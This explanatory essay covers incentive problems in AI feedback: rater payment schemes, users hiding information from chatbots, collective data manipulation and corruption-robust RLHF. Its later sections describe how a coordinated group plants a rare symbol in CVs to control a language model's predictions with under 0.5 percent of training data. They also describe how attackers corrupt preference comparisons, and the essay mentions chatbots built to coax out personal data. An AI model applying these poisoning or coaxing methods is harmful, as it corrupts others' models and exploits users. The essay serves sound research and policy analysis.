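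The proof assumes that there is a true order, which every rater sees with some error. That assumption is doubtful for matters of taste. A low-income student rating answers about college may know that 80 percent of the other raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant. If she prefers the answer that includes it, she will match another rater 20 percent of the time by saying so and 80 percent of the time by lying. Charging her for chance matches doesn't help, because she still expects to match more often by lying. Peer prediction therefore gives people who know their tastes are unusual a reason to hide them.

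Raters can also agree by using a feature that takes no effort to see. If they all choose the longer answer, they match every time, whatever the order on the screen. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* makes the general point that peer prediction methods also have equilibria in which nobody does the work needed to judge accurately. An expert could check a few pairs in which the longer answer is worse, but the company would then need the trusted answers that peer prediction was meant to replace.

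Manyika and colleagues, whose 2025 principal-agent model separates a rater's effort from her truthfulness, want a payment method to have three properties:

- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility*: as the name suggests, raters should not be able to settle on answering without looking, as they do when everyone clicks left.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*: this belongs to the family of conditions under which honesty is a best response when others are honest, with ω as a parameter.
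- *Effort Competitiveness*: this concerns whether raters have enough reason to work hard.

Their own method, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is a proposal that they "hope to prove" has all three.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater could paste both answers into a chatbot and report whichever it picks. She might do this to save time, or because she thinks the chatbot is a better judge. None of the checks described so far would reliably catch her, because a good chatbot will get most test questions right and may well give the same verdict when a question comes up again.

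Peer prediction could pay a rater who relies on a chatbot more than it pays an honest rater. Suppose two raters use the same chatbot and agree on 95 percent of pairs (an invented figure), compared with 68 percent for two careful people. If raters would agree on half of all pairs by chance, a rule that pays $1 per match and deducts 50 cents per pair for chance agreement would pay the chatbot users an average of 45 cents per pair and the careful raters 18 cents. Like the length of an answer, the chatbot's verdict is something both raters can see with little effort, and the rule rewards agreement based on it just as it rewards a shared human judgement.

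The company would then be training its model on another model's preferences while paying for human ones. It would also struggle to estimate how often this happens, since its usual measures of quality would look better as more raters did it. It could track how long raters spend on each pair or have them work in a supervised office, but both are easier to arrange for employees than for people working from home.

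### Users as raters

Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users. OpenAI sometimes shows a ChatGPT user two answers to her question and asks which one she prefers. The user knows what she wanted from the answer, but the company isn't paying her to judge carefully. It also can't insert a test question or repeat an old one, because she decides what to ask.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of different quality. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, and careless ones about half the time. If μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness, she chooses it with probability

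½ + η × (μ − ½)

Suppose μ is 0.74. A rater who picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5. With 50 comparisons, chance typically moves her percentage by about seven points, so the company can identify most raters who choose at random but can't measure attention precisely.

It also needs a value for μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or only one-fifth attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ.

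The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. They kept the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. Removing the rest raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by one to six percentage points. Filtering did not help when the two models that produced the answers were equally good, because attentive and careless users then behave alike.

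A real user may have a good reason to choose the weaker model. If its answers are shorter and she likes short answers, the filter will classify her as careless and discard her choices. The method also doesn't give users a reason to pay more attention. Cai and Li mention credit points or badges for attentive feedback, but users who wanted the points would do best to guess which answer came from the stronger model.

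### When there is no preference to report

All these methods try to get a person to report what she prefers or to work out whether she has done so. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, explicitly state the assumption that each pair of answers has a hidden true preference. They estimate this preference together with how reliably each rater reports it. A five-to-nothing vote then influences the model more than a three-to-two vote. They describe the true preference as a statistical tool and don't claim that every question has one correct answer.

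Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a stable opinion to estimate. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, someone wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

It is hard to say which of these scores was honest. An honest rating matches the rater's opinion. If she has no opinion of a routine greeting, there is nothing for a score to match, and none of the three is a lie. A payment rule that makes honesty the best choice then doesn't determine which score she should report.

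The definition also fails when people form an opinion while answering. One rater twice scored a chatbot's neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both scores could be sincere, but a company that wants a single preference has to decide which circumstances count.

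They propose four checks:

- Ask about the same item again later. Very different answers suggest that the person has no opinion.
- Ask about the same content in different words. If the answer changes, she may be forming an opinion from the wording.
- Change the order of the answers, to see whether she is choosing by position.
- Ask about several items that involve the same value, to see whether her answers fit together.

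PRISM contained 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as having no opinion behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, and four as mistakes about the task. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. Since they examined only inconsistent scores, these numbers don't show how common the problem is among all ratings.

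In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful requests were. The researchers compared scores for pairs of requests they judged equivalent, and one in six comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. That person may have had a settled view of sabotage but not understood the second request.

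Carelessness could explain some of the other cases too. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and content. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, although someone can pass an attention check and later lose interest. Liu and colleagues' repeated questions can't separate carelessness from other causes, because their formula treats all inconsistency beyond a small allowance as lack of effort. Extra pay might help a bored rater, but it can't help a rater who has no opinion about "Hello" to form one.

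Consistent raters may also understand the same word differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass all four checks, and the company would mistake this difference in interpretation for a difference in taste. It would have to interview raters or compare patterns of answers across groups to tell which it was.

Dropping inconsistent raters also changes what the model learns about harm. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them raises the average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

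Paying raters for consistency could make them appear to have preferences they don't have. A rater who has no opinion but earns a bonus for repeating her answers can consistently follow a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer. A "no preference" button would let her be honest, and survey researchers have found that answers change greatly when people can say they don't know. But if the company pays as much for pressing the button as for making a choice, a lazy rater can press it every time, and if it pays less, raters without an opinion have a reason to make one up.

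## Why do people hide information from a system that could use it against them?

A customer often knows exactly what a service is worth to her and keeps it to herself, because a company that found out could charge her that much. Suppose a service is worth 10 to her in each of two months, and the company charges 6 in the first. If she accepts, the company works out that she would pay more and charges 10 in the second month. If she refuses, it assumes she values the service less and cuts the price to 4. Let δ be the weight she gives the second month compared with the first:

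accept: (10 − 6) + δ × (10 − 10) = 4

refuse: 0 + δ × (10 − 4) = 6δ

She therefore refuses a good offer whenever δ is more than two-thirds. The company then earns 4 over the two months instead of 16, and she goes a month without something worth 10 to her.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. In planned economies, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, so managers held back production. Like the listener who skips a song she likes, the customer gives something up now to change what comes later. But a music service that understood why she skipped the song could use that to serve her better, while this company would raise the price if it understood what the customer was doing.

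### Learning prices from a patient buyer

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study this problem in online advertising. Websites sell advertising space through automatic auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. That bidder pays the reserve price, a minimum set by the seller. Because the same advertiser may buy thousands of spaces a day, the seller's software can learn what to charge by tracking which prices she accepts and refuses.

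The obvious choice for the seller is a no-regret algorithm, which here means one that over time earns nearly as much as the best fixed price. If a buyer honestly accepts every price up to her value, the algorithm ends up charging close to that value. But if she accepts only prices below one cent, it ends up charging less than one cent, and the faster it learns, the sooner this happens. The algorithm still meets its guarantee, because a buyer who behaves this way would have rejected any higher price.

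Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They call the difference strategic regret. It depends on how patient the buyer is, which they measure by adding up the weights she gives to all T rounds:

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T

With values and prices on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that for any algorithm the seller might choose, there is a buyer for whom

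strategic regret ≥ T_γ / 12

If the buyer cares about every round equally, the seller loses at least one-twelfth per round on average, however long it has to learn. If each round matters only 90 percent as much to her as the one before, the seller's minimum total loss stays below 1 however many rounds there are. The actual loss may be larger and may grow with the number of rounds. But Amin and colleagues give algorithms whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero against a buyer who discounts later rounds in this way, under some assumptions about her values.

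One of their algorithms shows why a buyer's impatience helps the seller. It starts at the highest price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and keeps it the same after each acceptance. Suppose a space is worth 50 cents to the buyer, the price has reached 45 cents, and each refusal lowers it by 1 percent. Refusing costs her 5 cents now and saves her 0.45 cents in each later round. With the 90 percent weights, all the later rounds together count as much as nine present ones, so refusing would save her about 4 cents and she should accept. A fully patient buyer with 1,000 rounds to go would save $4.50 and should refuse.

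The seller still needs many rounds. For the impatient buyer in this example, the paper's upper bound on the seller's loss is 41 percent of the possible revenue over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to 4 percent if the seller lowers the price in smaller steps.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient. An advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release, while the website can wait for its money. They also cite Edelman and Ostrovsky's study of search advertising, which found that buyers' strategic bidding reduced the seller's revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys later work in which bidders manipulate the reserve price. People may be more patient about their personal lives than advertisers are about films. If an insurer learns of someone's illness, the disclosure could cost that person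 money for decades.

### What people tell chatbots

Many people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32 percent of AI users, and 43 percent of parents, said they had told an AI something they kept from friends, family, colleagues or doctors. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot and benefits from alarming results, but academic researchers have also found that people disclose a lot. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances.

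Unlike the customer in the two-month example, chatbot users often don't know what the company will do with what they tell it. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 53 percent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 percent knew that courts and police can demand those conversations. Some of today's frankness may therefore depend on a misunderstanding and could disappear as people learn the rules.

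People who are worried tend to hide some details and share others. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites earlier work in which people shared health and lifestyle information but withheld details that identified them directly. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, every participant knew before the study that they could leave sensitive details out, but only three mentioned disguising them, for instance with a placeholder. Afterwards, every participant described ways to disguise details, including making them up.

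Invented details are harder for a developer to handle than missing ones. If a man leaves out his age, the record has a gap, but if he says he is 35 when he is 60, the record looks complete.

People's caution also depends on how the chatbot asks. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their instructions and underlying model. Some just chatted, some asked openly for personal information, and some offered help before asking. Others were sympathetic, told stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. The chatbots designed to collect information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach was the most effective, yet people saw little more risk in it than in an ordinary chatbot. Some participants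 gave vague or fictitious answers to the chatbots that asked openly. People seem to protect themselves from systems that look nosy, but less so from harmful ones that don't.

### Promising not to use the information

A company could try to encourage honesty by promising not to use what it learns. In the two-month example, it could promise to charge 6 in both months whatever the customer does. She would accept both times and gain 8, and the company would earn 12. If she is patient, both are better off than when she refuses the first offer, which leaves her with 6 and the company with 4.

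But after she accepts in the first month, the company could earn another 4 by breaking its promise. Something has to stop it, such as a contract, a regulator or the risk of losing customers. That risk deters the company only if customers can tell it has broken its promise. She would notice a price of 10 immediately, but a chatbot user can't tell from the answers whether the company has trained a model on their conversations.

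The company also needs a reason to make the promise. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a seller gains nothing from basing prices on past purchases if buyers look ahead and respond strategically. But a seller whose customers are impatient or don't know about the practice would lose money by giving it up, and the DuckDuckGo survey suggests that many chatbot users don't know how companies use their conversations.

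Some companies make limited promises. IlSoftware.it's *DuckDuckGo lancia l'allarme*, an Italian news report, mentions that OpenAI does not train on conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode and that Anthropic has different terms for consumers and businesses. But people may misunderstand these promises. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used the privacy controls and many were wrong about what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

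A believable promise might lead people to share more. According to TechRadar's *We are telling AI chatbots our biggest secrets*, 44 percent of British AI users in a survey by Proton said they would be far more willing to share sensitive information if guaranteed that it would not be used for training. Proton has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a private chatbot. What people say they would do is also weak evidence of what they would do.

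A company can promise only what it will do itself. Bradley Heppner, an American executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his defence, which he later sent to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court, did not protect the reports. One reason, according to Mondaq's *Negating Attorney-Client Privilege*, was that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because the provider's terms allowed it to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The judge also pointed out that a chatbot is not a lawyer.

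Stronger terms might help in another case, but they would not be enough on their own. National Law Review's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?* (2026) warns that paying for a service or changing its privacy settings may not protect a conversation, but suggests the result might differ if a lawyer directed the client to use a business service with confidential terms. The law is also unsettled. Business Today's *Your chats with AI chatbot could land you in trouble* (2026) reports that another judge, Anthony Patti, let a woman representing herself keep her ChatGPT conversations private. He described such programs as "tools, not persons" and treated the conversations as her own preparation for the case.

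Deleting conversations is more reliable than promising to keep them secret, because a company can't hand over what it no longer has. But Mondaq's *Think Before You Chat* reports that the FBI found about 31 documents recording Heppner's exchanges when it searched his home, so deletion by the company would not have helped him.

### Limiting the effect of each report

A company can limit how much any one report matters instead of promising to ignore what people report. McSherry and Talwar proposed doing this with differential privacy, a technique from privacy research, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). A differentially private method uses chance to turn many people's data into an outcome. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome only slightly, so the outcome reveals little about that person.

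Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, give an equivalent definition in terms of utility. A method is ε-differentially private if, whatever the others report and whatever a person wants (as long as her utility is never negative),

expected utility after one report ≤ e^ε × expected utility after any other report

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a lie can raise a person's expected utility by at most about 10.5 percent. Someone who expects a utility of 50 from honesty can expect at most about 55.3 from lying. The method is therefore approximately strategyproof when utilities have an upper limit, and it needs no payments.

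McSherry and Talwar's main tool is the exponential mechanism. It gives every possible outcome a score and picks one at random, with

probability proportional to exp(ε × score / (2Δ))

where Δ is the most that one person can change any score. Imagine a software company that asks 1,000 customers for the most they would pay, up to $10, and then sets one price for everyone. The score of each price is the revenue it would bring in, so Δ is $10. Suppose only two prices are possible. At $6, 700 people would buy and the revenue would be $4,200. At $5, 740 people would buy and the revenue would be $3,700. With ε at 0.1, the company chooses $6 with a probability of 92.4 percent.

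If a customer who would pay $10 claims that her limit is $5, the apparent revenue at a price of $6 falls by $6, and the probability of that price falls to 92.2 percent. Her lie saves her about a fifth of a cent on average.

The main weakness of this approach is that honesty gains a person almost nothing over lying. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that under McSherry and Talwar's methods every report is nearly as good as every other, and that lying can even be a person's best strategy. A customer who doesn't want to reveal that she is rich, or can't be bothered to think about her limit, might type any number. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) likewise warns that even a small concern about privacy can outweigh the small or non-existent benefit of telling the truth.

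Nissim and colleagues also complain that the theory gives no guidance on how to choose ε. A smaller ε weakens the incentive to lie but makes the outcome less accurate. If the software company lowered ε to 0.01, it would choose the more profitable price only 56 percent of the time.

Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding, so that a customer buys the software if the price is within the limit she reported and otherwise goes without it. The customer who claims $5 would then miss the chance, 92 percent of the time, to pay $6 for software worth $10 to her. Someone who overstates her limit might have to pay more than the software is worth to her.

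Nissim and colleagues use a lottery to discourage lying. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each person will attend her favourite of the two. The government usually picks the pair with a method like McSherry and Talwar's, but occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns people to programmes according to their reports. Suppose the programmes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a woman who falsely ranks her second choice last, to improve the chances of her first. A random pair has a one-in-three chance of leaving out her first choice, in which case her lie sends her to the programme worth 1 instead of the one worth 2. If the government picks at random 3 percent of the time, she loses 0.01 on average by lying. In a large enough population, her report has so little influence on the usual method that she gains less than 0.01 there by lying.

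Differential privacy gives weaker protection when a system uses the same person's data repeatedly. Pai and Roth note that two methods with the same ε have a combined guarantee of 2ε, and a larger ε means weaker protection. A service that used a customer's data every day with ε at 0.1 would have a combined ε of 36.5 after a year, which gives her almost no protection. Differential privacy is also a poor fit for personal prices, because a company can't use what it learns about a customer to set her price if that price can hardly depend on what she did.

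### Keeping help apart from judgement

A company can still learn from each customer if it keeps her data out of her own price. Suppose the price she sees in the second month depends only on what other people did in the first. If she refuses an offer of 6, she then loses 4 and gains nothing. Amin and colleagues note that pricing is strategyproof when sellers learn only from previous buyers. But the price then reflects what people in general will pay, so the company can't charge each person the most she would pay.

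The same principle applies to assistants at work. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools as one way other people can gain access to conversations. A new accountant may avoid asking how to do something she ought to know already if her manager can read her questions. She then learns less, and the company can't see which tasks its staff find difficult. The company could let the training department see totals for the whole office and keep individual conversations from managers. Employees would have to trust that arrangement, which might be easier if an outside firm held the records.

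Keeping data separate protects only the information people give to get help. A health insurer that can't read a customer's conversations with a medical chatbot still has to ask whether she smokes, and if she does, she has a reason to say no. The insurer then has to require a medical test, penalize false statements, or charge smokers and non-smokers the same.

Tran and colleagues' experiment suggests that separating purposes may not be enough to reassure people. They showed each participant 30 short descriptions of someone sharing the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and varied who received the conversations, why, and under what conditions. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had given consent, or if the company had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or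 whether the purpose was research or advertising. Participants may have objected to all sharing, or the descriptions may have missed the distinctions they care about. The study measured opinions about sharing, not whether people would tell a chatbot less.

An assistant that might report its users both helps and judges them in the same conversation. A bookkeeper who suspects that her employer's invoices are fraudulent might want to ask an assistant what to do, but she processed some of them herself, so a report to the authorities would harm her. If she values the advice at 5 and the harm at 200, she will ask only if she thinks the chance of a report is below 2.5 percent. A broad reporting rule could therefore silence people who want to do the right thing, while a careful fraudster could avoid being reported by describing the same invoices as part of a novel. A narrow, published rule, such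 as reporting only immediate threats to life, would let the bookkeeper ask safely and still cover the most urgent cases.

### Is it wrong to hide things from an AI?

The customer who refuses a price of 6 isn't lying, and the company has no particular right to know what she would pay. Shops don't tell customers the lowest price they would accept. Hiding information is harder to defend when someone else bears the cost. If a smoker hides her habit from an insurer that charges smokers more, other customers may pay higher premiums as a result.

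Some people hide information because the truth could put them in danger. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried that the systems would infer their health conditions or choices, and they had little confidence that the law would protect them. Some used private browsing or intended to. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes LGBTQ+ people who did not want to tell a chatbot about their identity because the data might reach someone who would misuse it. People who have not come out to those around them may find a chatbot's company especially valuable, but a leak could also harm them the most.

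Hiding information can also protect other people. Someone who asks for advice about her marriage also reveals things about her husband without his consent. Participants in the same study raised this concern. She shows consideration for him by leaving out his name or changing details that don't affect the advice.

Inventing details is riskier than leaving them out, because the assistant may base its advice on the invented ones. A pregnant woman who asks about a medicine can safely give a false name, but she can't safely say she isn't pregnant. If she doesn't mention the pregnancy, the assistant can at least ask about it or give a general warning.

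Hiding information distorts what a system learns, even when it is justified. If one in ten users has a certain illness and half of them hide it, the records will show it in only one in twenty. A developer who trusts those records will underestimate how many people need help, and the error will be largest for the conditions that people have most reason to hide.

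## What changes when people coordinate or mean harm?

When Ann, Ben and Cho's assistant uses the median of their requests, none of them can gain by misreporting. But if Cho opens two extra accounts and uses each to request 7, the five requests are 4, 4, 7, 7 and 7, and the setting rises from 4 to 7. The proof that the median is strategyproof assumes that each person sends only one report.

Strategyproofness, as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, protects only against a person who changes her report alone, not against people who change their reports together. The penalties for manipulable rules in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* have the same limit.

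Suppose the three colleagues vote on whether the assistant should add jokes and footnotes, and each feature needs a majority. The table shows what each feature is worth to them.

| | Jokes | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 5 |
| Cho | −5 | −5 |

If everyone votes honestly, both features lose by two votes to one. But if Ann and Ben agree to vote for both, they gain 4 each and Cho loses 10. Neither could have gained by voting dishonestly alone, because majority voting on each feature is strategyproof. For the same reason, each does better by breaking the deal if the other keeps it. If Ben keeps his promise and Ann votes against footnotes, she gets jokes without footnotes, which is worth 5 to her. A secret ballot would therefore make such deals harder to keep.

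Extra accounts also weaken differential privacy's protection. With ε at 0.1, a person with one account can gain at most 10.5 percent of her expected utility by lying, but with ten accounts that limit rises to 172 percent. A company could check identities to limit each person to one account, but people who use a chatbot anonymously for their own safety would have good reason to refuse.

Incentives also depend on the designer knowing roughly what people want. A strategic rater wants a model that suits her, or wants to be paid. Someone who wants the model to fail may not care about losing her fee, so the designer has to assume that she might report anything, and has to limit how much of the data she can affect. The median still helps, because a single vandal in Cho's place can't move the setting from 4. If vandals take two of the three places, they can choose any setting.

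### Changing data by agreement

Groups can also have ordinary reasons to change their data, such as low pay. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, reverse the problem of strategic classification, which Hardt also helped to develop. Here it is the people who anticipate what the company's algorithm will do. A share α of them agree on how to change their data, and the company trains its system on

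α × (the group's changed data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

In the paper's main example, the group wants the system to associate a chosen signal with a chosen result. Freelancers might want it to treat a harmless formatting symbol in a CV as a sign that the applicant is a web developer. The group's critical mass is the smallest share of people who can achieve a given success rate.

The critical mass a group needs depends heavily on how rare its signal is. Suppose 30 ordinary CVs on a platform already contain the symbol, none of them from a web developer. If 31 group members use the symbol in CVs labelled "web developer", most CVs with the symbol now have that label. A system that predicts the most likely label will then treat the symbol as a sign of a web developer. If 3,000 ordinary CVs contained the symbol, the group would need more than 3,000 members. A group also needs fewer members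 if the ordinary data link the signal only weakly to other labels.

Hardt and colleagues tested this by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten IT skills in nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs. In each run, a simulated group added a rare dash to its members' CVs. When members could also change their labels, they consistently controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs.

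Changing the text alone was harder, and required the group to alter about 10 percent of the CVs in the target category, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole training set for the three categories tested. At that level, the model reliably included the target skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. The group did better when the researchers scrambled some of the labels, because the other evidence in the CVs became less informative. It did worse when the model had less training, although in a 2024 revision Hardt and colleagues corrected the formula for the effect of the model's errors.

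These simulated members followed instructions perfectly, and the company did not try to stop them. A real company could delete unusual symbols before training. The experiment therefore shows how little data a group may need against an unprepared company, but it doesn't measure how often real groups would succeed.

A group can also try to make a system ignore something. For example, video makers who don't want a video's length to affect its ranking could give each video the label that would be most likely if nobody knew its length. To do this, they need to know how labels vary across the platform, which they can estimate better by pooling their data.

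The approach also works on recommendations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a large model that suggests songs for playlists. Adding one song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often, although changing a single playlist had little effect.

Real groups also have to persuade people to join. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this problem to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why people leave others to do the work. Suppose a group's success is worth S to each member, joining costs c, and outsiders receive a share γ of the benefit anyway. Joining is worthwhile if S − c is greater than γS, or

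S > c / (1 − γ)

If the burden of joining is 0.1 and outsiders get 80 percent of the benefit that members get, the benefit to members (S) has to be above 0.5 for joining to be worthwhile. Once the group is large enough to produce that benefit, everyone has a reason to join. Until then, someone has to pay people to take part or find people who will join for other reasons.

### Helping other people's feeds

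Some people try to influence algorithms for the sake of others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also cites a campaign by TikTok users to promote books by marginalised authors, whose work they believed the algorithm was suppressing.

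A service can neglect a minority without meaning to. It can't show every item to every user, so it looks for broad patterns in people's tastes and ignores weak ones. Suppose 100 readers value only a bestseller and four value only an obscure novel, all at 1. The strength of each pattern (its singular value, in linear algebra) is the square root of the number of readers who share it, so it is 10 for the bestseller and 2 for the novel. If the service ignores patterns weaker than 3, it recommends the bestseller to everyone.

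Now suppose 20 of the bestseller's fans help by acting as though they valued the novel at 0.8. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 3.7, and the service starts recommending the novel to the four readers. Five helpers would raise it only to 2.7, which is not enough. But if the helpers acted as though they valued the novel at more than 1, the service would recommend it to them instead of the bestseller.

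Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign like this improves recommendations for a neglected group and makes nobody else's worse. The protest also benefits the platform it is aimed at, whether the platform wants accurate recommendations or just more activity on the site. But the model doesn't count the time helpers spend on books they don't want, so they may be worse off than it suggests.

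To test the idea on real data, the researchers trained a small language model to recommend books, using records from about 85,000 users of the book site Goodreads. They then simulated a campaign for ten authors whose books the model rarely recommended to interested readers. Before the campaign, the model recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to only one of the 15 test readers who had chosen it, and afterwards it recommended the book to 14 of them. For each of the ten authors, the model reached at least 90 percent of interested readers after the campaign, and its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

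However, the simulated campaign included 80 percent of the users who liked popular books, which is far more than any real campaign could expect. Each author also had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work, but the demands of retraining limited how many versions they could try.

### When groups get in each other's way

Several groups may try to influence the same system without knowing about one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups. In some cases, groups that almost always succeeded alone succeeded only about a quarter of the time when both acted at once.

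Some of these conflicts were accidental. In one case, the groups chose different symbols and target jobs, but the software that prepares text for the model treated the two symbols as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair of symbols, two small groups helped each other. The groups would have struggled to predict either result without access to the model.

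Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when the researchers drew the groups from people with very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how alike its members were.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how the groups' sizes and the similarity of their goals affect the outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds limits on each group's success that the group can calculate while knowing only part of the others' plans. These limits could help groups avoid campaigns that are bound to fail, which would distort the company's data without benefiting the members.

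### Learning from corrupted feedback

People can also abuse the feedback they give on deployed models. Researchers working on robust RLHF study how well a developer can train a model when some of the comparisons are false, whatever the reason. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share ε of it. The attacker may change the raters' choices, the answers they compared, or both.

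Their method fits a reward model while leaving out the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst. It does this by fitting the model, dropping those comparisons and refitting, repeating until the improvement is small. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, as the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues does.

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A and the fitted rewards differ by about 1. If an attacker switches five of those votes to B, the split becomes 68 to 32 and the gap falls to 0.75. Dropping the five most surprising votes, all of them for B, raises the gap to 0.92. But if nobody had attacked, dropping five votes would have raised the gap to 1.2, overstating the raters' preference for A.

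It can also backfire when opinion is closely divided. Suppose honest voters prefer A to B by 52 to 48, and an attacker switches three votes from A to B, giving B a lead of 51 to 49. The three votes that fit worst are now votes for A, so dropping them increases B's lead to 51 to 46. The full method learns from many related comparisons, which may reveal the error, but a single question provides no other evidence.

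Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. If the data cover all the relevant features well, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε. With poorer coverage, it grows with the square root or even the fourth root of ε. In the fourth-root case, the developer might have to remove 15 of every 16 corrupted comparisons to halve the limit. Collecting more data doesn't bring the limit to zero if the same share of it is corrupted.

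Other methods make different assumptions about the attacker:

- *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an error term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison, and assumes that it is zero for most of them.
- *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) lets the attacker see each honest choice before deciding whether to reverse it, but limits the total number of reversals. The developer knows an upper limit on that number.
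- *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several agents learning together, with a limit that again depends on the square root of ε.

A developer who hires 200 raters and checks who they are can make a reasonable guess at how many might be hostile. On a site where anyone can open a hundred accounts, any figure for ε is much less reliable. The guarantees also concern average performance, and a model can do well on average while behaving badly on the rare kind of request where a planted signal has its effect.

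These methods can't distinguish a saboteur from an honest person with unusual preferences. In the college-admissions example, a developer who dropped the worst-fitting 20 percent of comparisons could remove every choice made by the students who need information about the Pell Grant.

### Which of these should a designer prevent?

A campaign for a neglected author and an attack on a chatbot can use similar methods. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their work is technically close to research on data poisoning, but call it "decidedly not adversarial" because the people coordinating are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's. Karan and colleagues object to calling one side attackers and the other defenders because this assumes that the system is worth defending. A designer therefore needs to consider who is harmed and whether the people involved had a better way to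 be heard.

When drivers agree to refuse badly paid rides so that a pay algorithm learns to offer more, they are doing something close to going on strike. The refusals are real, and much of the harm falls on the company, although some passengers wait longer. A designer who filtered out coordinated refusals would be taking the company's side in a pay dispute. Freelancers who used a symbol to claim skills they didn't have would be harder to defend, because clients would hire the wrong people and honest freelancers would lose work.

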